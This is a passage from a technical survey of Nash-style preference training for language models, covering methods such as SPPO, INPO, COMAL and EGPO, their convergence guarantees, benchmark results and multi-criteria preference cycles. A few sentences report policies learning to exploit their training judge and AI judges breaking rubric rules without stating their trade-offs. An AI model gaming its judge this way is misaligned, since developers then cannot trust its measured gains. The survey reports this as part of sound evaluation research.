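| 0 (maximal lottery) | 50% | 33% | 17% | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 47% | 37% | 16% | 50.3% |
| 0.03 | 41% | 42% | 17% | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 42% | 25% | 52.1% |
| 1 | 33% | 34% | 33% | 53.3% |

At τ = 0.1, B is the most likely response instead of A, and a rival that always answers B beats the policy 52.1% of the time. B gains because the penalty keeps the policy near the uniform reference, and B has the highest win rate against a uniform opponent. That win rate is the Borda score, which the maximal lottery was supposed to avoid using. So with a strong penalty, Nash training slightly favours the same response as a reward model trained on evenly sampled pairs.

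The loss in win rate is small here because the majorities are narrow and the reference policy spreads its probability roughly evenly. The penalty matters more with a real reference policy, which may give one response a thousand times the probability of another. Relative to the reference, π*_τ multiplies the odds of one response against another by at most e^(1/τ), since win rates differ by at most one. That factor is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 but only 2.7 at τ = 1, so at τ = 1 a response that the reference almost never produces stays rare even if the maximal lottery includes it.

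Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) write in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that a stronger penalty makes training converge faster, but to a policy further from the equilibrium of people's actual preferences.

### Turning the update into a regression: SPPO and INPO

Multiplicative weights specifies a new probability for every response, but a developer can't set those probabilities directly. Two methods from 2024 turn this update rule into a loss that ordinary fine-tuning can minimise. Both use a judge's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model to them.

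Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), by Wu, Sun and colleagues, starts from the logarithm of the update:

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η · P(y beats π_t) − log Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over all responses, so SPPO replaces log Z with η/2. This is a good approximation when η is small or the win rates are similar, because a policy wins exactly half the time against itself. In the first round of the example, η/2 is 2.5 and the true value is about 2.507. The loss for each sampled response is then

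(log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η · (P̂(y) − 1/2))²

where P̂(y) is the estimated win rate of y against the current policy. A response that wins half the time should keep its probability, and one that wins 60% of the time should have its log-probability raised by 0.1η.

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the winner and the loser, so it can fall while the winner's probability stays the same or drops, as long as the loser's drops more. SPPO gives each response its own target. Wu, Sun and colleagues think this is especially important when there is only one pair of responses per prompt.

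SPPO estimates the win rates by sampling K responses and comparing every pair, so the number of comparisons grows with K². Its guarantee covers only the average policy, and it has no penalty for moving away from the original reference policy. In the long run, the last policy should circle as in the table. A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), adjusts the win-rate margin by how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are.

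Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) targets the regularised game instead. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, use the mirror-descent update with the current policy as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t))

(They write η for the inverse of the step size. The formulas here keep η as the step size throughout.) To get rid of Z, they compare two responses, because the constant cancels in a ratio. For a pair in which y won and z lost, let

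h = log(π(y)/π(z)) − ητ · log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(z)) − (1−ητ) · log(π_t(y)/π_t(z))

The loss is the average of (h − η/2)² over the pairs. It needs only the judge's choice for each pair, not a win rate, because both responses are drawn from the current policy. Over many pairs, each response is compared with a representative sample of the policy's other responses, so its wins and losses average out to its win rate. Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove that this loss has the same minimum as one that uses the true win rates.

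The experiments departed from this recipe. For each prompt, Zhang, Yu and colleagues sampled eight responses, ran a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst, and used only those two in the loss. The tournament takes 11 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed for all pairs. The two selected responses are no longer representative draws, so the proof doesn't cover them. When people's preferences on a prompt are cyclic, the winner can also depend on which responses are compared first. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the tournament starts with A against B, C wins, but if it starts with B against C, A wins.

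INPO's last policy satisfies

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 32C² / (τ²(T+1))

where C is the larger of 1 and Bτ, and B is an assumed limit on how far the log-probability of any response moves from its reference value. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, object that nobody has verified this assumption. With exact updates it does hold, with B = 1/τ. Each update averages the old log-ratio between the policy and the reference with a win rate divided by τ, apart from a constant, and win rates lie between 0 and 1. C is then 1, and the bound is four times Nash-MD's. A network trained on a finite sample of pairs comes with no such limit, so the objection stands for real training.

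### Moving the reference: COMAL

With a fixed reference policy, the last policy converges, but not to the target. Wang, Ma and colleagues solved this by updating the reference policy during training. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) independently found the same solution in *COMAL* (Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm), whose outer loop has two steps.

1. Solve the regularised game for the current reference policy.
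2. Make the solution the new reference policy, and repeat.

If the policy is already the maximal lottery, the loop leaves it unchanged, because no other policy can beat it and moving away would incur a penalty. Otherwise, each solution is closer to the lottery than the last one. The table shows this loop with τ = 0.1 for the hundred people.

| Games solved | A | B | C | KL from the maximal lottery | Strongest rival wins |
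|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.087 | 53.3% |
| 1 | 33% | 42% | 25% | 0.065 | 52.1% |
| 2 | 35% | 47% | 18% | 0.050 | 50.9% |
| 3 | 39% | 47% | 13% | 0.041 | 51.1% |
| 4 | 45% | 45% | 11% | 0.034 | 51.2% |

The policy still circles, but it spirals inwards. The KL divergence falls every time, as the theorem guarantees. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the strongest rival's win rate will fall, and here it rises a little after the second game.

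Liu and colleagues tested this on a cycle with much larger majorities, in which people prefer b to a and c to b 90% of the time, and a to c 80% of the time. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO (a related method) and SPPO all circled away from the equilibrium. INPO converged to a policy that other policies could beat, and only COMAL reached the equilibrium.

For the inner games, Liu and colleagues use the same update as INPO and prove a faster convergence rate. With a fixed step size η of at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), each update multiplies the bound on the distance by 1 − ητ/2. This is called linear convergence because the bound falls along a straight line on a logarithmic plot. At τ = 0.1 and the largest allowed step, the bound falls by about 1% per update, so it takes about 235 updates to fall to a tenth. In the running example, Nash-MD's bound guarantees the same reduction only after more than 360,000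 updates.

Solving each game exactly would be slow, but Liu and colleagues prove that approximate solutions are enough if each makes sufficient progress. They train their language models for 18 iterations and change the reference after every six, which makes three games. In the running example, the policy is at 39%, 47% and 13% after three games, still some way from 50%, 33% and 17%.

The proof for COMAL also assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response that the initial model can produce. This assumption holds for the hundred people but fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner. It is very unlikely to hold for a language model, which can produce many bad responses that any sensible equilibrium would exclude. COMAL may well converge without the assumption, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

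Moving the reference also partly defeats the penalty's purpose, because the policy can drift further from the original model with every game, and a judge's mistakes can accumulate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk and report little damage on standard benchmarks after 18 iterations.

### Looking ahead: extragradient and optimistic methods

Multiplicative weights drifts outwards because each update responds to the policy as it was, and by the time the update is complete, the policy has moved. Extragradient methods correct for this by taking a trial step first. In EGPO, by Zhou and colleagues, one update consists of:

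1. a trial step, π_trial(y) proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t))
2. the real step, which starts again from π_t but uses win rates against the trial policy: π_{t+1}(y) proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y beats π_trial))

A single update on the running example shows the effect, even without a penalty. At the uniform start, the KL divergence from the maximal lottery is 0.087. With η = 5, multiplicative weights increases it to 0.094, while the extragradient step reduces it to 0.080.

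Zhou and colleagues prove that EGPO's distance to the regularised Nash policy shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per update. If the win rates are noisy, the policy still converges at this rate, but only to within a distance that depends on the noise. They also show that, with a small enough τ, EGPO gets within ε of the original equilibrium, measured by the duality gap, in a number of updates that grows like 1/ε.

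The theorem requires a step size η of at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of responses. For three responses and τ = 0.1, the guaranteed reduction is 1.4% per update, better than the 1% that Liu and colleagues prove for the simpler method. It falls below 1% with five responses and to about 0.000005% with a million, so the theorem gives no useful rate for a language model. In simulations on small games, EGPO was consistently among the fastest methods, so it may converge faster than the theorem guarantees.

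Another advantage of EGPO, which doesn't depend on this rate, is that each half of its update can be written as a single gradient step on a loss. SPPO and INPO define each new policy as the minimizer of a loss, which training reaches only approximately, and the resulting errors can build up from round to round. EGPO's exact step needs pairs drawn uniformly from all possible responses, nearly all of which are gibberish. Zhou and colleagues approximate this by sampling from the model at a high temperature, restricted to the ten most probable tokens at each position.

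Optimistic methods save the extra comparisons of the trial step. They use the change in win rates since the last round to predict the next ones:

π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_t(y) · exp(η · (2 · P(y beats π_t) − P(y beats π_{t−1})))

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) applies the idea to language models under the name ONPO. The duality gap of ONPO's average policy shrinks like 1/T, compared with the 1/√T that Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove for INPO's average policy. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that the last policy of the optimistic update above converges linearly to the original equilibrium without any penalty, after a slower initial phase. In their analysis, a response whose probability has become exponentially small can recover exponentially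 fast. Like COMAL's theorem, theirs requires an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability.

The guarantees so far mostly assume exact win rates. Last-iterate convergence is harder with only sampled outcomes. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reports that when players see only their own payoffs, the error of the average policy after t rounds can shrink like t^(−1/2), but the error of the last policy shrinks at best like t^(−1/3) in expectation, or t^(−1/4) with high probability. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many rounds for the average policy and at least 8 or 16 times as many for the last policy.

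The paper also proves that the last policy converges at the faster rate of t^(−1/2) if each player can see what the other did. Preference training meets this condition automatically, because the developer has both responses in every comparison. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) improves the result so that the error also grows as slowly as possible with the number of responses, up to logarithmic factors. Both papers treat games small enough to write down as a table, so they don't provide a method for training a language model. They do show that deploying the last policy doesn't have to require extra comparisons.

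### More than two players

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single opponent is too narrow a test for a policy that has to satisfy many kinds of people. In their method, MNPO, each policy competes against a population of others, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. They report that MNPO keeps the equilibrium guarantees of two-player methods and does better on instruction-following benchmarks.

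It is less clear that more players improve the target. If a policy's payoff is its average win rate over a population, competing against the population is the same as competing against one opponent that picks a member at random. The maximal lottery already has an expected win rate of at least one half against every such opponent. A population could still help during training. For example, a population of past versions of the model acts somewhat like the average that multiplicative weights needs, and may reduce the circling. Adding players does not add judges, however, so the preference model still lacks the opinions of the people it left out.

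### The methods compared

The table shows how many models a developer has to keep during training, including the one being trained, and how many judge calls each prompt requires per update. The number of calls includes each pair in only one order. K is the number of sampled responses.

| Method | Target | Guarantee | Models kept | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with multiplicative weights | Maximal lottery | Average policy, gap of order 1/√T | Every past policy, for the guarantee to apply | K(K−1)/2 |
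| SPPO | Maximal lottery | Average policy, gap of order 1/√T | Every past policy for the guarantee, 2 in practice | Order K² |
| Nash-MD | Regularised Nash policy | Last policy, KL at most 8/(τ²(T+1)) | 2 | 1 |
| INPO | Regularised Nash policy | Last policy, KL at most 32C²/(τ²(T+1)) | 3 | 1 in theory, 11 for K = 8 in the experiments |
| COMAL | Maximal lottery | Last policy, if an equilibrium includes every response | 3 with INPO as the inner method | Same as the inner method |
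| EGPO | Regularised Nash policy, or the maximal lottery with a very small τ | Last policy, linear, but slower with more responses | 3 | 4 |
| ONPO | Maximal lottery | Average policy, gap of order 1/T | Every past policy, for the guarantee to apply | Depends on how it samples pairs |
| MNPO | Equilibrium of a game with several players | Similar to two-player methods | The policy, the reference and the opponents | Depends on the number of opponents |

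## Running the fine-tuning, and what the results show

In practice, a developer has a few responses per prompt and a fallible judge instead of the exact win rates that most of the theory assumes. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Corby Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, has an exact version for the theory and a simpler one for practice. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, November 2026) includes an independent re-implementation of the practical version.

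### One pipeline, step by step

Tsai and colleagues started from two open-weight chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They split the prompts into three parts and used one part per round. OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the teacher. Each round had five steps:

1. Sample five responses to each prompt from the current model, and add one response by GPT-4o.
2. Show GPT-4o all six responses in a single query and have it rate each from 0 to 6, with a point for each of six criteria such as relevance, correctness and concision.
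3. Treat every response with at least 5 points as a winner, and pair it with every response rated at least two points lower. A one-point lead is enough when the model's response beats GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own responses highly.
4. Add some pairs from earlier rounds: up to 30% of the last round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before.
5. Train on the pairs once with the DPO loss, using the model from the start of the round as the reference policy.

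For a winner y and a loser z, the DPO loss is

−log σ(d), where d = τ · [log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − log(π(z) / π_t(z))]

Here π_t is the model at the start of the round and τ is 0.1. The loss falls as the model raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

A full run took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs and about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o. Rating all six responses to a prompt together takes one call, instead of the 30 needed to compare them pairwise in both orders.

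### Where practice leaves the theory

In the exact version of DNO, a response's reward is its win rate against the current policy. These win rates rank the responses within a round, but the ranking changes as the policy changes, which lets the method handle cyclic preferences.

A rating on a fixed rubric doesn't change with the policy in this way. If GPT-4o gives B 6 points and A 4, it will presumably do so in every round, so training will keep pushing the model towards B. The practical version therefore brings back the single score that Nash training was meant to avoid. Rating six responses side by side may restore a little of the dependence on the competition. In the Llama run, GPT-4o's average rating of its own responses fell from 4.86 to 4.26 over the three rounds, but the prompts also changed from round to round, so Tsai and colleagues can't tell whether stronger competition caused the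 drop.

The margin rule also removes close contests. If the ratings followed average win rates, A, B and C would get almost the same number of points. None of the three pairs would pass, and the model would learn nothing about how people choose between them.

The margin comes from the loss. For each pair, the exact version's loss is lowest when σ(d) equals a target, σ(the difference between the two win rates). Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target is never above σ(1), or 73%. For B against A at the start of training, it is 51%. The DPO loss replaces the target with 100%, which σ(d) can't reach at any finite d, so widening the gap keeps lowering the loss throughout training.

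Rosset and colleagues justify the replacement by rescaling. Multiplying the win rates and the KL penalty by the same constant changes the targets but not the best policy. With a constant of 10, a difference of 0.5 in win rate has a target of 99%, while a difference of 0.05 has a target of only 62%. The DPO loss is then a good approximation for large differences, so the pipeline keeps only those. But a two-point difference on a rubric may not correspond to a large difference in win rate, and Tsai and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

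The last departure from the theory is that the pipeline runs three rounds and keeps the final model. The theory guarantees that the average of all rounds' policies approaches the maximal lottery, but none of the experiments evaluates that average.

### What the re-implementation found

Tsai and colleagues tested their models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4o was again the judge, and compared each model's response with one that GPT-4o had written. Judges tend to favor long responses, so the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long.

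| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| after DNO round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
| after DNO round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 3,626 |
| after DNO round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| after ordinary DPO instead | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, for comparison | 41.4% | 39.9% | 1,873 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
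| after DNO round 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |
| after ordinary DPO instead | 7.1% | 5.9% | 1,465 |

The gains are large, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama ended up ahead of the 70-billion one. But GPT-4o wrote the teacher's responses, rated the candidates, supplied the opponent's responses and judged the result, so some of the improvement may come from sounding more like GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues on judges' bias toward models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. On a measure of this bias, the average advantage was about 24% when the same model generated the training data and judged the outcome, and 3% to 9% when the generator and judge were different models from the same family.

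As a partial check, other models did the rating. With Llama 3.1 70B as the rater, the smaller Llama reached 40.1% and kept 62% of the gain. With Mistral Large as the rater, the Mistral model reached 16.3% and kept 82%. GPT-4o was still the final judge, and Tsai and colleagues had no record of which model wrote the teacher's responses in those runs.

They also removed parts of the procedure from the Llama run, one at a time, in a separate configuration.

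| Variant | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's response always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Each change lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6 to 9 points. The last variant started from a different checkpoint and scored 10 points below a full run from that checkpoint. But the raw win rates barely differ, apart from a three-point drop when the model trained only on pairs the teacher won, so most of the apparent benefit comes from the length adjustment. The adjustment raised the score of the full procedure, which had the longest responses, and lowered the scores of all four variants. One would expect a correction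 for length to do the opposite, and Tsai and colleagues had not validated the adjustment for responses this long.

Every result comes from a single run. The full procedure with the standard two-point margin scored 45.3% in the main run, 43.9% in the component tests and 37.7% in a test of different margins. The margin test used separate scripts and capped the number of training steps. The spread among these scores is about as large as the effect of removing a component. Switching between two learning rates also changed the win rate against an older GPT-4 model by 5 to 10 points.

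The number of responses sampled per prompt, by contrast, hardly mattered. With one sample instead of five, the model reached 44.9% using a tenth as many training pairs. Every pair in that run compared the model's response with GPT-4o's, since there was no second sample from the model. When trained only on pairs of its own responses, the model scored 37.0%. This suggests that learning from a stronger model contributed more than self-play did.

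All of these runs date from 2024, and the models are now well behind the best. Tsai and colleagues still consider the design lessons useful. They also say they did not test how the method handles intransitive preferences.

### Do Nash methods raise win rates?

The first language-model experiment with Nash training, in 2023, used the task of summarizing Reddit posts. Munos and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model of the same size on about 93,000 human comparisons. The preference model matched human choices on 78% of test pairs, and the reward model on 76%. They then trained 13 policies from the same starting model for 10,000 steps each, and used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger model not used in the training, to compare every pair of policies.

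The best Nash-MD policy beat every other policy in the comparison, including RLHF (59.8% of the time) and plain self-play (59.2%). Self-play won 48.9% of the time against RLHF, which is a tie given a margin of error of about two points. Nash-MD's win rate against RLHF depended heavily on how much of the starting model went into the opponent, ranging from 28% to 60% across six settings. Munos and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration of how to apply the method, not as proof that it is better, because RLHF relied on a different learned model and they had not tuned the methods thoroughly.

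The INPO experiments show most clearly where later gains come from. Zhang and colleagues used INPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, once with a reward model as the judge and once with a pairwise preference model. They compared INPO with SPPO and with iterative DPO, which also samples new responses each round but doesn't aim for an equilibrium. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions.

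| Method | AlpacaEval, reward model | AlpacaEval, preference model | Arena-Hard, reward model | Arena-Hard, preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.3% | 28.5% | 24.2% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | – | 32.8% | – | 29.2% |
| INPO | 37.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% | 37.8% |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled, and the starting model scored 16.0%. INPO beat iterative DPO by 14 points with the preference model and by 9 points with the reward model. The reward model can't represent cyclic preferences, so handling cycles can't explain the 9-point gain. That gain more likely comes from INPO's loss, which has a finite target for each pair and keeps the policy close to both the last round's model and the original one. Removing the term that keeps it close to the original model lowered the AlpacaEval score by one or two points.

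The preference model added another 5 points on AlpacaEval and 3 on Arena-Hard. Cycles might account for some of this gain, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such preference models are also more accurate than reward models on RewardBench. Better judgments on ordinary pairs would be enough to explain the gain.

INPO also raised the model's average over six academic benchmarks from 55.5% to 60.0%, although its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 30.2% to 28.9%. Methods that don't use game theory can also do well on AlpacaEval. Tsai and colleagues cite a length-controlled score of 44.7% for another 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that relies on a single score per response, though that model started from a stronger checkpoint than INPO's.

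Three papers from 2026 report gains in other settings. In one, Wu and colleagues find that the multiplayer method MNPO outperforms two-player Nash methods on instruction-following benchmarks. They also report better alignment when annotators differ and when the evaluation mixes several policies.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies INPO's update to diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The probability of a finished image is too hard to compute, so the method compares, at individual steps, how well the model predicts the noise in the preferred image and in the rejected one. It also replaces INPO's finite target with a logistic loss, much as the practical version of DNO does. Hu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on human choices between images, and report consistent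 improvements over earlier preference-based methods.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that does not change the model's weights, so it also works with models available only through an API. When a user sends a prompt, the Best-of-Nash algorithm samples N responses, has a preference model compare every pair, solves the resulting game exactly, and draws the answer from the solution. If a model gives responses A, B and C a probability of one third each, eight samples will include all three 88% of the time. The algorithm then draws from the maximal lottery, whereas if C is missing, A wins outright.

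A second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the exact solution with repeated updates and returns the average policy over all rounds. Averaging takes almost no compute here, unlike in fine-tuning, because a policy is a list of N probabilities. Most of the compute goes to comparing pairs of responses, which both algorithms must do for every prompt a user sends. Eight responses require 28 comparisons.

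For both algorithms, Hosseini and colleagues prove that the duality gap is at most a small constant times ε · C, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C is one divided by the probability of the model's least likely response. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. C is 3 when there are three equally likely responses, but for a language model it is so large that the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. In experiments on three datasets, both algorithms clearly improved on the base model, and on Reddit summaries they matched a fine-tuned model.

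These results make a reasonable case that Nash-style training raises win rates, but they don't establish that it does so by handling cycles. The usual benchmarks are poorly suited to testing this. AlpacaEval compares a model with one fixed opponent, and the best reply to a fixed opponent is a single answer. Against an opponent that always answers A, a model that always answers C would win 60% of the hundred people's votes, while a model that had learned the maximal lottery perfectly would win only 50% and so look worse.

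### Direct tests on cycles

A direct test is to train on preferences known to be cyclic and check whether the result matches the maximal lottery, computed in advance. The 2024 paper that proved a single model can find a minimax winner by self-play included two such tests, but neither used a language model.

The first experiment used three options and three groups of simulated people. Each group had a consistent ranking, but the combined preferences formed a cycle. The researchers varied the group sizes, which changed the minimax winner, and self-play came very close to that winner across the range of sizes. A policy trained on a reward model typically ended up choosing one option, even though the researchers kept updating the reward model with new comparisons.

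The second test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface, which the researchers divided into wedges that met at the center. A run lost to any run that ended in the next wedge ahead, and within a wedge, ending further from the center was better. No direction is best under these rules, so the minimax winner spreads its runs evenly around the edge. At any given moment in training, the robot mostly headed in one direction, but that direction rotated through full circles, so its average behavior was right. A developer who kept only the last model would probably have a robot that always heads the same way. Last-iterate methods are meant to solve this circling problem.

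Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran a test on an actual language model, though a very simple one. They used Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, before any instruction tuning. The only prompt asked for a favorite color out of red, blue and green, and ended with the beginning of the answer, so that the model just had to supply the color. The simulated population consisted of three equal groups with these rankings:

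- red, green, blue
- green, blue, red
- blue, red, green

Two thirds of the population therefore prefer red to green, two thirds green to blue, and two thirds blue to red. The researchers generated 2,048 comparisons, picking two colors and a person at random for each. They trained one policy with RLHF and another by self-play, where a color's payoff was its share of wins in the dataset.

The self-play policy gave each color about a third of the time, which is the maximal lottery. The RLHF policy always answered green. All three colors should have had equal scores, but random variation in the data and training gave green a slight lead. Without a KL penalty, that was enough for the policy to put all its probability on green.

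However, the conditions made an even split easy to reach. The researchers gave the self-play policy a bonus for randomness. Even a weak bonus can keep the policy at an even split, because every color then wins half the time and the policy gains nothing by favoring one. They also replaced 10% of each training batch with colors drawn uniformly at random. Their algorithm returns the average of all the policies from training, so the result could be an even split even if the policy kept circling. The researchers used none of these measures for the RLHF policy.

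Another of their experiments partly answers this objection. It used the population described earlier, in which a majority prefers blue but red has the highest Borda score. Self-play gave blue nearly all the probability, while RLHF did the same for red. So the bonus was not strong enough to override a clear majority, though it could still have decided the outcome in a symmetric cycle.

Liu and colleagues used an artificial game with unequal majorities, in which only COMAL reached the equilibrium, but this test also involved no language model. None of these tests involved real people's judgments or responses longer than a word. They show that the algorithms can find a maximal lottery when the preferences are known and the options are few, but not whether fine-tuning can find one among a chatbot's long responses.

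An uneven cycle, such as the preferences of the hundred people, would make a better test of a language model because different explanations of its behavior predict different results. A model choosing at random would give A, B and C a third each. Reward training with a weak penalty would produce B almost every time. A model that copied people's first choices would give 20%, 45% and 35%. Only a model that had learned the maximal lottery would give 50%, 33% and 17%.

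### Checks before deployment

A developer can catch most of the problems above with a few additional measurements.

Comparing the final model with every saved checkpoint, not just the previous one, can reveal circling. In the multiplicative-weights example from the last section, round 15 beats round 8, round 22 beats round 15, and round 29 beats round 22, each with 51% to 52.5% of the vote. Yet round 29 wins only 47.7% against round 8. Someone who tested each model only against its predecessor would see steady progress. Detecting differences this small takes many comparisons. Munos and colleagues used 2,000 per pair, for a margin of error of up to 2.3 percentage points.

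Checkpoints are only a sample of possible rivals. A stronger test is to freeze the final model and train a new one to beat it. If the rival wins 57% of the time, the final model is at least seven points short of the target. If the rival fails to win, the result is less conclusive, because its training may have been too weak. The rival can also learn to exploit the judge. Munos and colleagues trained one policy purely to beat the starting model. With PaLM 2 as the evaluator, it beat the starting model 94% of the time but beat the RLHF policy only 15% of the time. The RLHF policy had beaten the same starting model 99% of the time.

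Benchmarks usually hide diversity, so it has to be measured separately. Tsai and colleagues generated their test responses at a temperature of 0.001, which makes the model choose its most probable token almost every time. At that temperature, a model that had learned the hundred people's maximal lottery would answer A. A developer can see the mixture by sampling perhaps 100 responses to the same prompt at the temperature users will get, grouping the ones that give the same answer, and counting each group. If every response makes the same point, differences in wording don't make the policy mixed. Where the pairwise preferences are known, the developer can compare the counts with the maximal lottery.

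The average alone does not describe response length well. After three rounds of DNO, Llama's responses averaged 3,786 characters, but the median was 2,796, and about 5% of the responses reached or nearly reached the generation limit. A few very long, sometimes truncated responses had pulled up the average. Mistral's average grew more than fivefold. Comparing only responses of similar length would show whether the new model is better or just writes longer responses, without relying on the benchmark's statistical adjustment.

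Finally, developers should evaluate the model with a judge that had no role in training, preferably from a different model family, and check a sample of its verdicts against people's. Munos and colleagues' self-play policy beat RLHF 74% of the time according to the preference model it had trained on, with the KL penalty included, but only 49% according to PaLM 2. The penalty accounts for some of that difference, so developers should compare the two judges' win rates without it. If the gain is still much larger under the training judge, the model has probably learned preferences specific to that judge.

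## When the cycles come from several criteria

Developers often give an AI judge a list of criteria instead of asking which response is better overall. As noted earlier, even a careful judge who follows the majority of criteria can then have cyclic preferences. Suppose the rankings on accuracy, clarity and tone are:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
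| Worst | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and tone.

Economists have long known about such cycles. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, presented a theory that predicts circular preferences when people choose by many criteria. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, uses the same table for three universities compared on research, teaching and outside impact, and considers the resulting cycle reasonable. If the criteria have different weights, the cycle persists as long as each has less than half the total weight.

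### Do judges count criteria?

AI judges sometimes follow the majority of criteria even when their instructions forbid it. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave six open-weight models the exact result on each of five criteria, so that the models only had to combine them. The instructions explicitly banned majority voting and allowed the models to name a winner only if one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The criteria conflicted in 1,345 pairs, and the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of them. In 577 cases a model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order, and that response was always ahead on more criteria.

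Turning on reasoning nearly eliminated the problem, with three models breaking the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But most rubrics don't include a rule for conflicts. When Pan and colleagues showed GPT-6.1-sol the responses themselves and left the trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176 of 400 presentations where the criteria conflicted. In 119 of those, it didn't state the trade-off it had made.

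The five criteria in this test were all pass or fail, and a majority rule can't produce a cycle with such criteria. The response that is ahead on more criteria is the one with more passes, so counting passes ranks the responses. Cycles are only possible with finer distinctions, like the best, middle and worst in the table. A developer can therefore avoid this kind of cycle by using a yes-or-no checklist, but this ignores how well a response meets each item.

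Criteria also have to conflict often enough. In 78% of about 30,000 comparisons in HUMAINE, a dataset of human comparisons on four criteria, one response was at least as good as the other on all four and better on at least one. Such a pair can't be part of a cycle, because if A is at least as good as B on every criterion, A also beats anything that B beats. If other responses conflict as rarely as these, at most 22% of triples could form a cycle this way. The real share is probably much lower, since all three pairs in a triple have to conflict.

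### Merging the criteria or keeping them apart

The simplest way to train on several criteria is to merge them into one preference. The developer gives each criterion k a weight and takes the weighted average of P_k(y beats z), the probability that y is preferred to z on that criterion alone. The result is an ordinary preference, cyclic or not, and any method from the earlier sections can train on it. The hundred people's combined preference is also an average of this kind, with the four groups as criteria and the group sizes as weights.

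The weights then determine the policy, sometimes unexpectedly. With weights of 40% for accuracy, 35% for clarity and 25% for tone, the maximal lottery for the table gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%. Each response's probability is one minus twice the weight of the criterion on which it comes second. B gets the least because it comes second on accuracy, which has the largest weight.

Merging also rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose there are only two responses, and A is always more accurate while B is always clearer. The maximal lottery always gives A if accuracy has more than half the weight, and always B if it has less. With equal weights, every lottery is maximal, so no choice of weights singles out an even mix.

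In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) proposed the Blackwell winner, a target for preferences that involve several criteria. It is named after David Blackwell, who in 1956 extended game theory to payoffs made up of several numbers. Comparing two policies gives one win rate per criterion. The developer specifies a target set of acceptable combinations of win rates, and the Blackwell winner is the policy whose win rates stay closest to that set against the rival that pushes them furthest from it.

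If the target is to win at least half the time on every criterion, and the largest shortfall measures the distance, the Blackwell winner maximizes

the lowest value of P_k(π beats π′), over all criteria k and rivals π′

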